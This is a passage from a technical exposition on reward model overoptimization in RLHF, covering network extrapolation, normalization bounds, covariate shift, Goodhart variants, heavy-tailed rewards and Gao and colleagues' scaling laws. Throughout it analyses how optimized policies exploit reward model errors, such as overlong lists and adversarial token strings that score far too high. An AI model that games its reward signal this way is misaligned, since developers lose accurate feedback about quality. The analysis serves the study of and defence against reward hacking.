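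Training may also favor conspicuous features such as lists. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, calculated how strongly each pair changes the reward model. For the weights of the final layer, the size of the gradient is

$$\left(1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)\right) \cdot \lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winner and the loser, and h_w and h_l are their internal representations. The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the representations. Suppose the model gives equal scores to the two responses in each of two pairs, so that the error is 0.5 for both. If one pair's representations are 20 units apart and the other's are 2 units apart, the first pair produces an update of size 10 and the second an update of size 1.

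Xie and colleagues found that the reasoning pairs in the benchmark RewardBench had the closest representations and produced the weakest updates. In many of those pairs, the two responses are nearly identical except for one error. Dividing each pair's loss by the distance between the two responses' representations improved performance on the reasoning category by more than 5%. A bulleted answer and a plain paragraph presumably have quite different representations, so a reward model that sees each pair only once might learn about lists before it learns about faulty reasoning. Xie and colleagues didn't test lists specifically.

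### Straight lines beyond the data

Like the unit that computes max(0, n − 3), each unit in any ReLU network switches on or off at some boundary. Between boundaries, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Because a network has finitely many units, an input that moves away from the data in a straight line eventually crosses the last boundary, and from then on the output changes at a constant rate.

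Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes a classifier's confidence in some class approach 100%. In a reward model with the same structure, the gap between two scores would grow in the same way, and the predicted probability that one response wins would approach 0 or 1.

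They also show that this isn't true of every network. A radial basis function network adds up bumps centered on the training examples, and each bump fades to zero with distance. Far from the data, the network therefore assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes. In the list example, such a network would give a 40-item list a bonus of about zero, so its curve would be a milder version of the falling curve.

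In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the last boundary is usually close enough to the data for the theorem to matter in practice. They trained ReLU networks on several nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation, and the predictions straightened out almost immediately. For two-layer networks of infinite width trained with squared loss, they also proved that the slope at a distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof doesn't cover reward models, which use a logistic loss and many more layers, but the experiments showed the same pattern at various depths and widths.

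Linear extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that the networks in their theorem recover a linear function everywhere, given enough training data that extend in every direction. Correlated features can break this condition because some combinations are missing from the data, as in Xu and colleagues' example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Likewise, if every three-item response in the training data is also well written, the network has not been trained on a long, poorly written list.

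Most language models use smoother units than ReLUs. A common one, the GELU, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that input. Its output is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for very positive ones, so one might expect a GELU network to grow in one direction and flatten in the other. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exactness at Inference* by training networks with one hidden layer to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3.

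A GELU network of 64 units trained to fit x² had outputs that kept rising in both directions outside its training range. This happened because 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, so some units kept growing in each direction. The network's final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, fairly close to the slopes of x² at the edges of the training range, which are 6 and −6. At inputs of 200 and −200, it returned about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000. Of 15 networks with different widths and random starting points, 14 grew on both sides. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off in both directions, flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

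The three curves correspond roughly to real architectures. ReLU and GELU networks tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data, sigmoid networks flatten, and radial basis networks fall back. But none of the networks in these experiments resembles a language model processing text. Their input could grow to 200 or beyond, whereas text is limited, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs with a limited range, such as images. If a reward model accepts at most 8,000 tokens and each list item takes at least four, no response can have more than 2,000 items, and even the rising curve stops at 564 points. The score therefore can't rise without bound, and the last layers of most language models impose a much lower limit.

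### How normalization caps the score

In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, which can get large. Just before the output, a normalization step rescales the list. LLaMA's version divides every number by the root mean square of the whole list. The result, u, always has length √d, where d is how many numbers it contains. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. With w for the weights of the final sum, g for the gains and b for a constant, the score is

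$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i\, g_i\, u_i + b$$

This is a dot product of two vectors plus a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, so

$$|r - b| \le \lVert w \odot g \rVert \, \sqrt{d}$$

where w ⊙ g is the vector with entries w_i g_i. If d is 4,096, all the gains are 1 and w has length 1, then no response can score more than 64 points above or below b. Layer normalization, a common alternative, also subtracts the average from every entry first, but the cap is the same.

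A cap of 64 still allows two responses to differ by 128 points. At 0.28 points per item, the straight line wouldn't reach 64 until 227 items. Normalization also bends the curve before it reaches the cap, and a simplified calculation shows by how much. Suppose each list item adds the same small vector to the running list, in the direction of w and at right angles to everything else. If k is the length of that vector relative to the rest, n items add

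$$64 \cdot \frac{kn}{\sqrt{1 + k^2 n^2}}$$

points. To match the slope of 0.28 in the data, k has to be about 0.0044. Forty items then add 11.1 points instead of 11.3, and 227 items add 45 instead of 64. Up to three items, the two curves differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a point, so no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish them.

In real networks, the score may level off sooner. A transformer's attention layers compute weighted averages over tokens, so a network might represent the share of the text in lists, which can't exceed 100%, instead of the number of list items. The score could then level off after a few items. Whether it does depends on which features the network learns in training.

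*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a related result for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared loss. Without layer normalization, there is always some dataset for which the network's expected output grows without limit away from the data. With one layer normalization anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded for every dataset. In the paper's toy experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalization quickly leveled off. The input in those experiments was a single number, which soon dominates the vector being normalized. In the calculation above, a list item changes only a small part of a much larger vector, so leveling off takes far longer.

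The theorem still allows very high scores, because its bound is proportional to the number of training examples and is therefore very large for a typical preference dataset. Ziomek and colleagues say that the bound may be loose in ordinary cases. They also prove that the guarantee depends on how gradient descent chooses the weights. Other weights can fit the same data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs, even in a network with layer normalization. This is consistent with the cap derived above, which depends on the length of w ⊙ g, because normalization doesn't limit that length.

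### What training does to the hidden vectors

Measurements from trained reward models fill in the missing numbers. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, write the score as

$$r = \lVert W \rVert \cdot \lVert h \rVert \cdot \cos\psi$$

where W is the list of final weights, h is the hidden vector that represents the prompt and response, with any gains already applied, and ψ is the angle between them. They found that the length of W starts near 1 and stays there after training. The lengths of the hidden vectors were roughly 174 to 186 in a reward model built from Qwen2.5-3B and 91 to 93 in one built from Llama-3.2-3B.

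Since a cosine is at most 1, responses with hidden vectors of these lengths can't score above about 186 and 93. These ceilings could be higher for an unusual response, whose hidden vector might be somewhat longer if it puts more weight on entries with large gains. On ordinary pairs, Pukdee and colleagues' four linear reward models had average gaps of 9 to 11 points. Those are different models, but their results suggest that the ceilings are many times larger than ordinary gaps.

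Hong and colleagues also tracked the distance between the hidden vectors of preferred and rejected responses during training. It grew steadily over one pass through the data, much more for some pairs than for others. Soudry and colleagues' theorem describes growing weights on fixed features, but in these reward models the final layer's weights barely changed in length. Training increased the score gaps by moving the features apart.

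In the same paper, Hong and colleagues attribute what they call over-optimization to excessive variation in the length of h. They use the term for something closer to overfitting, where accuracy rises on familiar prompts and response sources but stalls or falls on new ones. To test for this, they trained reward models on about 51,000 examples with responses from 17 language models, then evaluated them on responses from four others. Penalizing training batches whose scores didn't sum to zero reduced the variation in the length of h and brought the reward models' rankings closer to the gold model's.

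That result supports a link between the two, but the hidden vector's length seems to vary too little to be the main cause. If the vector lengthens from 174 to 186 and its angle stays the same, a score of 10 rises only to 10.7. Most of the difference between a low score and a very high one must come from the angle between the hidden vector and W. In the simplified calculation, list items raise the score by turning the hidden vector toward W.

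### When predictions revert to a constant

The strongest evidence against the rising curve comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions, and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. The predictions usually moved toward a constant rather than becoming more extreme. This constant was close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input, such as the average label.

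Their explanation is that a trained network's weights respond strongly to the few directions that mattered in the training data. An unfamiliar input mostly lies outside these directions, so its signal weakens from layer to layer and the output comes mainly from the network's constants. They saw similar patterns in small image networks with and without layer normalization.

Rocha and colleagues argue that this finding and their own each hold for a different kind of network. They restrict their claim about endless growth to networks without normalization or bounded outputs, and point out that Kang and colleagues studied high-dimensional inputs. Reward models have both normalization and high-dimensional inputs, so on this account they should behave more like the networks that revert.

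But it isn't clear what score a reward model would revert to. For a model trained on ratings, the best constant score is the average rating. A model trained on pairs has no best constant because its scores have no fixed zero, and for the same reason training doesn't change b. If unfamiliar responses revert to a score of 0, they rank below ordinary responses to the same prompt when those score around 3, and above them when those score around −3.

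The final normalization also changes how reversion can happen. Even if the signal shrinks in earlier layers, normalization restores the vector to its full length. The score then stays near b only if the vector is nearly orthogonal to w, as a random vector usually is. In the example with 4,096 dimensions and a cap of 64, such a vector typically scores within about one point of b. A very high score requires close alignment with w, which hardly ever happens by chance.

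Optimization doesn't rely on chance to find exceptions, and Kang and colleagues report two. In the first, images of handwritten digits that they had deliberately altered to mislead the network produced stronger internal signals than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. The second was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Its predictions reverted as usual when they blurred the photographs, but it predicted higher and higher ages when they added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

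Both kinds of damaged photograph were unlike the training data, but only the noise added more of a feature that the network associated with age. A response with 40 list items resembles the noisy photographs. It is unfamiliar because it contains so much of something the reward model already rewards, and optimizing a policy against the reward model tends to produce unfamiliar responses of this kind. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) reports that current reward models often give high scores to unfamiliar, low-quality responses.

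A cap on the score would prevent this only if it were low enough. In the list example, no training response scores above 2.85, so a cap of 64 would still allow scores more than 20 times higher. A response with 40 list items and a quality of 0 scores 11, which is far below the cap but already higher than any response the annotators saw.

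## How optimization leaves the data: covariate shift and extremal Goodhart

A wrong score does little harm if the policy never writes the response that gets it. Before optimization, the policy rarely writes such responses, because annotators usually compared responses from the reference policy or similar models. Optimization changes which responses the policy writes and so changes the reward model's inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift. It also favors responses that the reward model scores too high. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which concerns what goes wrong when people select on an imperfect measure. The two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

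### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. For a reward model, the inputs are prompts and responses, and the rule is which responses people would prefer. If people judge the policy's new responses by the same standards as before, only the inputs have changed. Methods for covariate shift no longer apply if the developer also rewrites the annotation guidelines, because that changes the rule.

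The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each training example in proportion to its density ratio w. This is how many times likelier the example is under the new distribution than in the training data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w \cdot \text{error}], \qquad w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{train}}}$$

Suppose 90% of the training prompts are about cooking and 10% about tax law, while users ask about each equally often. The reward model's average error is 0.1 on cooking and 0.4 on tax law, so its average error over the training data is 0.13. To estimate the average error on users' prompts, we weight each training prompt by its topic's share of user prompts divided by its share of training prompts. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for cooking and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for tax law, which gives a weighted average error of 0.25.

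If the training data had no tax prompts, the density ratio for them would be infinite, and there would be no examples to weight. For responses, the ratio is almost never infinite, since a language model gives nearly every string some probability. But a finite ratio doesn't help if the sample contains no responses of the relevant kind. If one kind of response has a probability of 1 in a million in the process that generated the training data, a dataset of 100,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the weighted average will leave out this kind of response, even if the policy now produces little else.

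Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting weighting needs a sample of about e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the new distribution from the old one. A divergence of 5 requires about 150 examples, 10 requires 22,000 and 20 requires 485 million. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows that below the necessary size, weighting gets some averages badly wrong with high probability.

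Even above that size, a few very large weights can make the estimate unstable. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the influence of rare, very large ones. The mean squared error of the weighted estimate depends on the squares of the weights, so it can be infinite even when the KL divergence is finite.

### A shift toward high scores

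In the cooking and tax example, the users' interests had nothing to do with the reward model's mistakes. In RLHF, the developer optimizes the policy against the score, so the shift depends on the mistakes directly. Written for a single response, the earlier odds rule for the optimal KL-penalized policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the training responses came from the reference policy, the density ratio is e^(r/β)/Z(x). With β = 0.1, a half-point error in a response's reward changes its probability relative to the other responses by a factor of about 148, upward if the reward is too high and downward if it is too low.

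Reward model errors that cancel out in the training data don't cancel out under the policy. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, and are independent of quality. Under the optimal policy with β = 0.1, scores are too high by an average of 0.2²/0.1 = 0.4 points.

Rare faults show the effect more sharply. Suppose some kind of worthless response always gets the top score, and the reference policy produces it once in 10,000 responses. With best-of-1000, the system returns it whenever at least one of the 1,000 draws has the fault:

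$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

Selection has made the fault about 950 times more common, yet the returned responses are not far from the reference policy in KL divergence, the usual measure. For best-of-n, this divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1000. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, about 370 responses from the reference policy should be enough to estimate averages under best-of-1000. But a sample of 370 has only a 3.6% chance of containing the fault, so the rule works poorly for rare failures, even though it is a rough guide for typical averages.

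Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, but the KL penalty sets no such limit. Suppose a region of responses has a total probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and the reward model scores every response in it 2 points above every response outside it. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the region's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The odds rise from one in a million to about 485 to 1, so the region receives 99.8% of the probability.

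The KL divergence of this policy is about 13.8, so the penalty is 1.38 points, which is less than the 2 points the policy gains. More generally, a high-scoring region gets more than half of the probability when its lead exceeds β times ln(1/p), where p is its original probability. The change is abrupt as β falls. In this example, the region gets 2.2% of the probability at β = 0.2, 38% at β = 0.15 and 99.8% at β = 0.1.

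These figures describe the best policy for the objective, but training may not reach that policy. Reinforcement learning reinforces only responses that the policy has sampled, and a million samples from the reference policy have about a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million region. Training may therefore never discover an isolated error in the reward model. A score that rises with each added list item is easier to exploit, because reinforcing each small increase makes the policy more likely to sample even longer lists.

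### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2017 that at least four mechanisms produce this result, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines them more carefully. In each, optimizing a proxy for a goal breaks the relationship between the two.

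| Type | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for high values of the proxy also selects for its errors | The best marks on a noisy exam overstate the ability of those who got them |
| Extremal | Selection reaches conditions where the old relationship doesn't hold | A wind gauge reads too low above the speed it was built for |
| Causal | Someone changes the proxy without changing the goal | A teacher raises grades, and the pupils know no more than before |
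| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | Residents breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant, disputes this grouping, arguing that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. Neither objection undermines the distinction between regressional and extremal effects, which is the one that matters most for reward models.

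As an example of a regressional effect, suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Average quality is then half the score, so responses that score 2 have an average quality of 1, and those that score 6 have an average quality of 3. The score overstates quality by more as it rises, but choosing the highest-scoring response is still the right decision.

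The response with 40 list items is an example of extremal Goodhart. At that length, the weak correlation between lists and quality has probably reversed, so selecting more strongly for the reward model's score makes the result worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two kinds. With model insufficiency, one relationship holds everywhere, but the fitted model is a simplification that works only near the data, like a straight line fitted to a small piece of a curve. A better model or more data could in principle recover the right curve, though this may be very hard if the extra data cover the same narrow range. With a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point, so even a perfect fit to the observed region would fail past that point, and correcting the model requires observations from the new regime.

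Causal Goodhart effects can also occur in RLHF. For example, annotators may have preferred responses with lists only because careful writers tend to use lists. A policy that learns to add lists to careless answers would then raise the score without making the answers more careful. Best-of-n is less prone to this because it only chooses among responses generated by the reference policy, where lists may still be correlated with care.

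### Either one without the other

Covariate shift is a change in which inputs a model receives. Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy fails at its extreme values. The cooking and tax example has covariate shift but no Goodhart effect, because nobody selected responses for their scores and the reward model's errors on tax questions could go in either direction.

Under covariate shift, the damage that goes with a given reading stays the same, but with the wind gauge it can change. Suppose the needle can't go above 50 meters per second, so that winds of 50 and 70 give the same reading, and engineers have worked out how much damage goes with each reading at ordinary sites. At those sites, a reading of 50 nearly always means a wind of about 50. At sites chosen for their high readings, it often means a wind of 70, which does much more damage. Weighting the old readings can't correct the error,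 because nearly all the old readings of 50 came from winds of about 50. A reward model that cuts off long responses could have the same problem, since it gives two responses the same score if they differ only after the cutoff.

Best-of-1000 lies in between. The reward model scores 1,000 responses from the reference policy, which may be exactly the distribution it was trained on. If so, a monitor that compared all the scored responses with the training data would find no shift. The shift appears only in the responses the system returns, 9.5% of which have the fault.

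### Heavy-tailed errors and catastrophic Goodhart

The damage from optimization also depends on how large the errors can get and how quickly large ones become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law such as 1/x³. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the original policy.

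The proof constructs a policy that raises the probability of a very high score to a small but noticeable level. Under a power law where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, a score above 10,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹². A policy that instead produces such a score in one response out of 1,000, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Raising the threshold and lowering the frequency in proportion keeps the gain and brings the divergence closer to zero. Under an exponential distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same change produces a divergence of about 10, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce it.

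Kwa and colleagues then extend the result from score distributions to language models. A small KL divergence also limits how much true quality can change if quality is light-tailed, so a policy can have an enormous average score while its true quality is no better than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, and it does not require the errors to be independent of quality.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, their less technical account, adds that such a policy would be difficult to recognize from its outputs because it behaves normally almost all the time. They originally wrote "impossible" instead of "difficult", but changed it after a reader objected that the policy could learn to get extreme scores only if they occurred during training, where anyone who looked would notice them. They still worry about future training methods that make rewards harder for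 developers to inspect.

By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. They find a similar difference between heavy and light tails when, instead of applying a penalty, one keeps only the responses whose scores exceed a rising threshold.

Independence is essential to the good outcome, and they give a counterexample to show it. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores every response exactly, except those of middling quality, between −1 and 1, where its errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But above a score of 6, overrated middling responses outnumber excellent ones by more than a million to one. However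 high the threshold, the average quality of the selected responses can't get much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because the better middling responses need less luck to reach a high score, but either value supports their point.)

They think this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails. Optimizing for error may activate features that people dislike, which would lower quality as the error grows. They don't rule out another explanation, that the reward models used in those experiments had heavier tails.

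### What measured tails look like

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also applied the Hill estimator, which estimates the exponent of a power law from the largest values and settles on a stable figure if the tail is heavy.

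The Pythia scores for random text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts did too, and the Hill estimator didn't stabilize on those scores. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama result because a language model is a more realistic starting point for optimization than random tokens.

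Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so they also used a method designed for finding adversarial prompts to search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest score they found was only 2.24. Llama would produce that sequence with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so a policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. Selecting the highest-scoring of many ordinary Llama responses would raise the score far more at the same divergence.

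This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, at least in the form the theorem describes. No reward model with a limited input length can have a heavy-tailed score, because it has finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed curve describes the scores well over a large range. They also measured scores rather than errors. A light-tailed score usually implies a light-tailed error, though two heavy tails could in principle cancel. Their search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

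But light tails don't rule out the selection effects calculated above. In the one-in-a-million example, no score is more than 2 points above the rest, so the tail is as light as possible, yet the optimal policy gives the faulty region 99.8% of the probability. A sample of 16,000 responses would have only a 1.6% chance of including one from that region. The size of the error in this example also depends entirely on the kind of response, so the theorem about independent errors doesn't apply.

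Heavy tails may become more common if developers reward models for results in the outside world. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* mentions financial returns, which are heavy-tailed, and simulated robots that exploit errors in a physics engine to get values thousands of times larger than normal. A language model that grades on an open-ended scale might also be tricked into giving a huge score. Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it can create a new error. For example, if developers clip a stock-trading agent's profits, the agent has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

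### Penalizing large density ratios

One could also keep the scores and change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order α, where α is greater than 1:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

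The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, whereas this formula averages a power of the ratio, so a few very large ratios count for much more. The formula approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α goes to infinity. The policy in the power-law example made scores above 10,000 a billion times more likely, but only 0.1% of its responses had such scores. Its KL divergence was therefore only about 0.02, while its Rényi divergence of order 2 was 13.8.

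The two faults from the earlier calculations also differ in how much probability a policy could put on each without exceeding a given limit on KL divergence. The table compares them at a limit of 5.9, the KL divergence of best-of-1000.

| Restriction | Fault of 1 in 10,000 | Fault of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| KL divergence at most 5.9 | 71% | 48% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most 5.9 | 19% | 1.9% |
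| Largest density ratio at most e^5.9 | 3.7% | 0.04% |

Best-of-1000 meets the KL limit, but so do policies that produce the fault many times more often. We can therefore infer little from KL divergence alone about how often a rare fault will appear. Comparing KL and Rényi limits set to the same number is somewhat unfair to the KL limit, because a policy's Rényi divergence is never smaller than its KL divergence. The Rényi limit is therefore stricter, and it restricts improvements as well as faults.

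Zhang and colleagues derive the optimal policy under a Rényi limit. Instead of growing exponentially with the score, the density ratio is proportional to

$$(r - t)_+^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

where t is a threshold below which responses get no probability at all. With α = 2, a response 3 points above the threshold is made three times as much likelier as one that is 1 point above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the same 2-point difference would give a factor of 485 million.

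They also prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence caps how far the policy's average score can rise above the reference policy's, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about true quality, so the whole permitted increase could still come from errors in the score.

Their experiments address quality more directly, though the "gold" evaluator is itself a larger reward model. They optimized a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Since ordinary scores looked light-tailed, they created heavy tails by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. This preserves the order of all responses, so it doesn't change pair accuracy or which response best-of-n selects. But a KL-penalized policy responds to the size of the gap between scores, and the 8th power turns scores of 1 and 3 into 1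 and 6,561.

With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, the gold score rose at first and then collapsed while the training score kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold score generally rose and leveled off. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when a policy attacked an 8-billion-parameter reward model by sending it token sequences directly, without the prompt. This attack can produce nonsense that scores very high. They measured quality there with an older reward model, which may have its own weaknesses.

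The experiments used a penalty strength of β = 1 for every Rényi order. Higher-order divergences are larger for the same policy, so part of the extra stability might come from stronger regularization, which a lower learning rate or a larger KL penalty could also provide. The results support Rényi penalties when rare, extreme scores dominate training, but they provide less evidence about ordinary reward models with modest errors.

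### How training error grows under the policy

Another result from 2026 connects the density ratio to the reward model's average error. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume that true and predicted rewards both lie between 0 and 1. They prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\hat r - r^*]\right| \le C \sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

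Here r̂ is the reward model's prediction, r* is the true reward, L_train is the average squared error on the distribution that supplied the training data, and w is the density ratio. C is 1 when the policy's responses have the same distribution as the training data, and it grows as the two distributions move apart. The bound requires that w exist and that the average of w² be finite, so it does not apply when the policy writes responses that the process behind the training data could never have produced.

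Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two coefficients, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. The prompt coefficient is 1.67 for the shift from mostly cooking to half tax law. The policy coefficient is about 22 for best-of-1000 and 998 for the policy that puts 99.8% of its probability on a one-in-a-million region.

Such a large coefficient might look like an artifact of a loose bound, but it can be exact. Suppose the reward model is perfect except in the one-in-a-million region, where it gives worthless responses a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its average squared error on the training distribution is one in a million, so the square root is 0.001. Multiplied by 998, this gives 0.998. The policy's average error really is 0.998, because it writes worthless responses 99.8% of the time. (With rewards limited to this range, β = 0.05 gives the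 same policy as before.)

Developers can't simply compute this bound to check a policy. Tang and colleagues note that preference pairs usually aren't enough to calculate L_train, because it compares each prediction with an unobserved true reward. C is also difficult to estimate because, as in importance weighting, the largest ratios contribute most to it and belong to responses that a sample from the training distribution is likely to miss.

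Developers often clip the logarithm of each response's density ratio to keep a few extreme values from dominating the estimate and destabilizing training, but this weakens the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues prove that the resulting mismatch doesn't disappear with more data. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.1, the faulty responses have a log ratio of about 13.8 and a penalty of 1.38 points. If a developer clips the log ratio at 5, the penalty falls to 0.5 points, so a much smaller error in the score would outweigh it.

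If the training responses came from the reference policy and the prompts haven't changed, Tang and colleagues' coefficient C equals e raised to half the Rényi divergence of order 2. Limiting the divergence to 5.9 therefore keeps C below about 19.2, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on its training distribution has an average error of at most 0.19 under the policy. A limit on the KL divergence gives no comparable guarantee, because C can be infinite while the KL divergence is finite.

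## What real reward models do with unfamiliar responses

Most of the reward models in the calculations so far were hypothetical. Researchers have also optimized policies against trained reward models and tracked the effect on quality, searched for text that these models score far too high, and edited one feature of a response at a time to see which version scores higher. Trained reward models make the predicted errors, but they behave less regularly than the list example.

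### The rise and fall of the gold score

In the best-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI studied how far one can optimize against a reward model before true quality suffers (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Their gold evaluator was a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They had a language model write pairs of responses and labeled the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each one.

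The small models' scores kept rising as optimization continued, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient a describes the gains from optimization and b the losses, and each method has its own values for both. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it is half of what the first term alone would give, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain disappears at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-n and about 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

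Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Although n grew 60-fold, d rose only from about 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation is smaller than it sounds.

Larger reward models held up better, with b falling smoothly as they grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while a single pass through four times as many did substantially better. New comparisons can contain differences between responses that the old ones lacked. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

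Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score at a given distance from the original policy didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the policy stop moving away from the original sooner, as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain why the gold score falls, because they would only slow its rise. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart and give answer length as an example. Longer answers might be better across the range of lengths in the training data but stop being better at some length beyond it. In a footnote, they report that in other experiments with the same setup, optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would be preferable.

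This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone don't establish it. Errors that depend on quality can also keep selection from improving quality, even when no response is unfamiliar, as Kwa and colleagues showed with their counterexample.

The Rényi-penalty experiments of 2026 showed the same general pattern. The gold score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, though the experimenters had first raised the training scores to a high power. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. The earlier calculations for rare faults support this advice.

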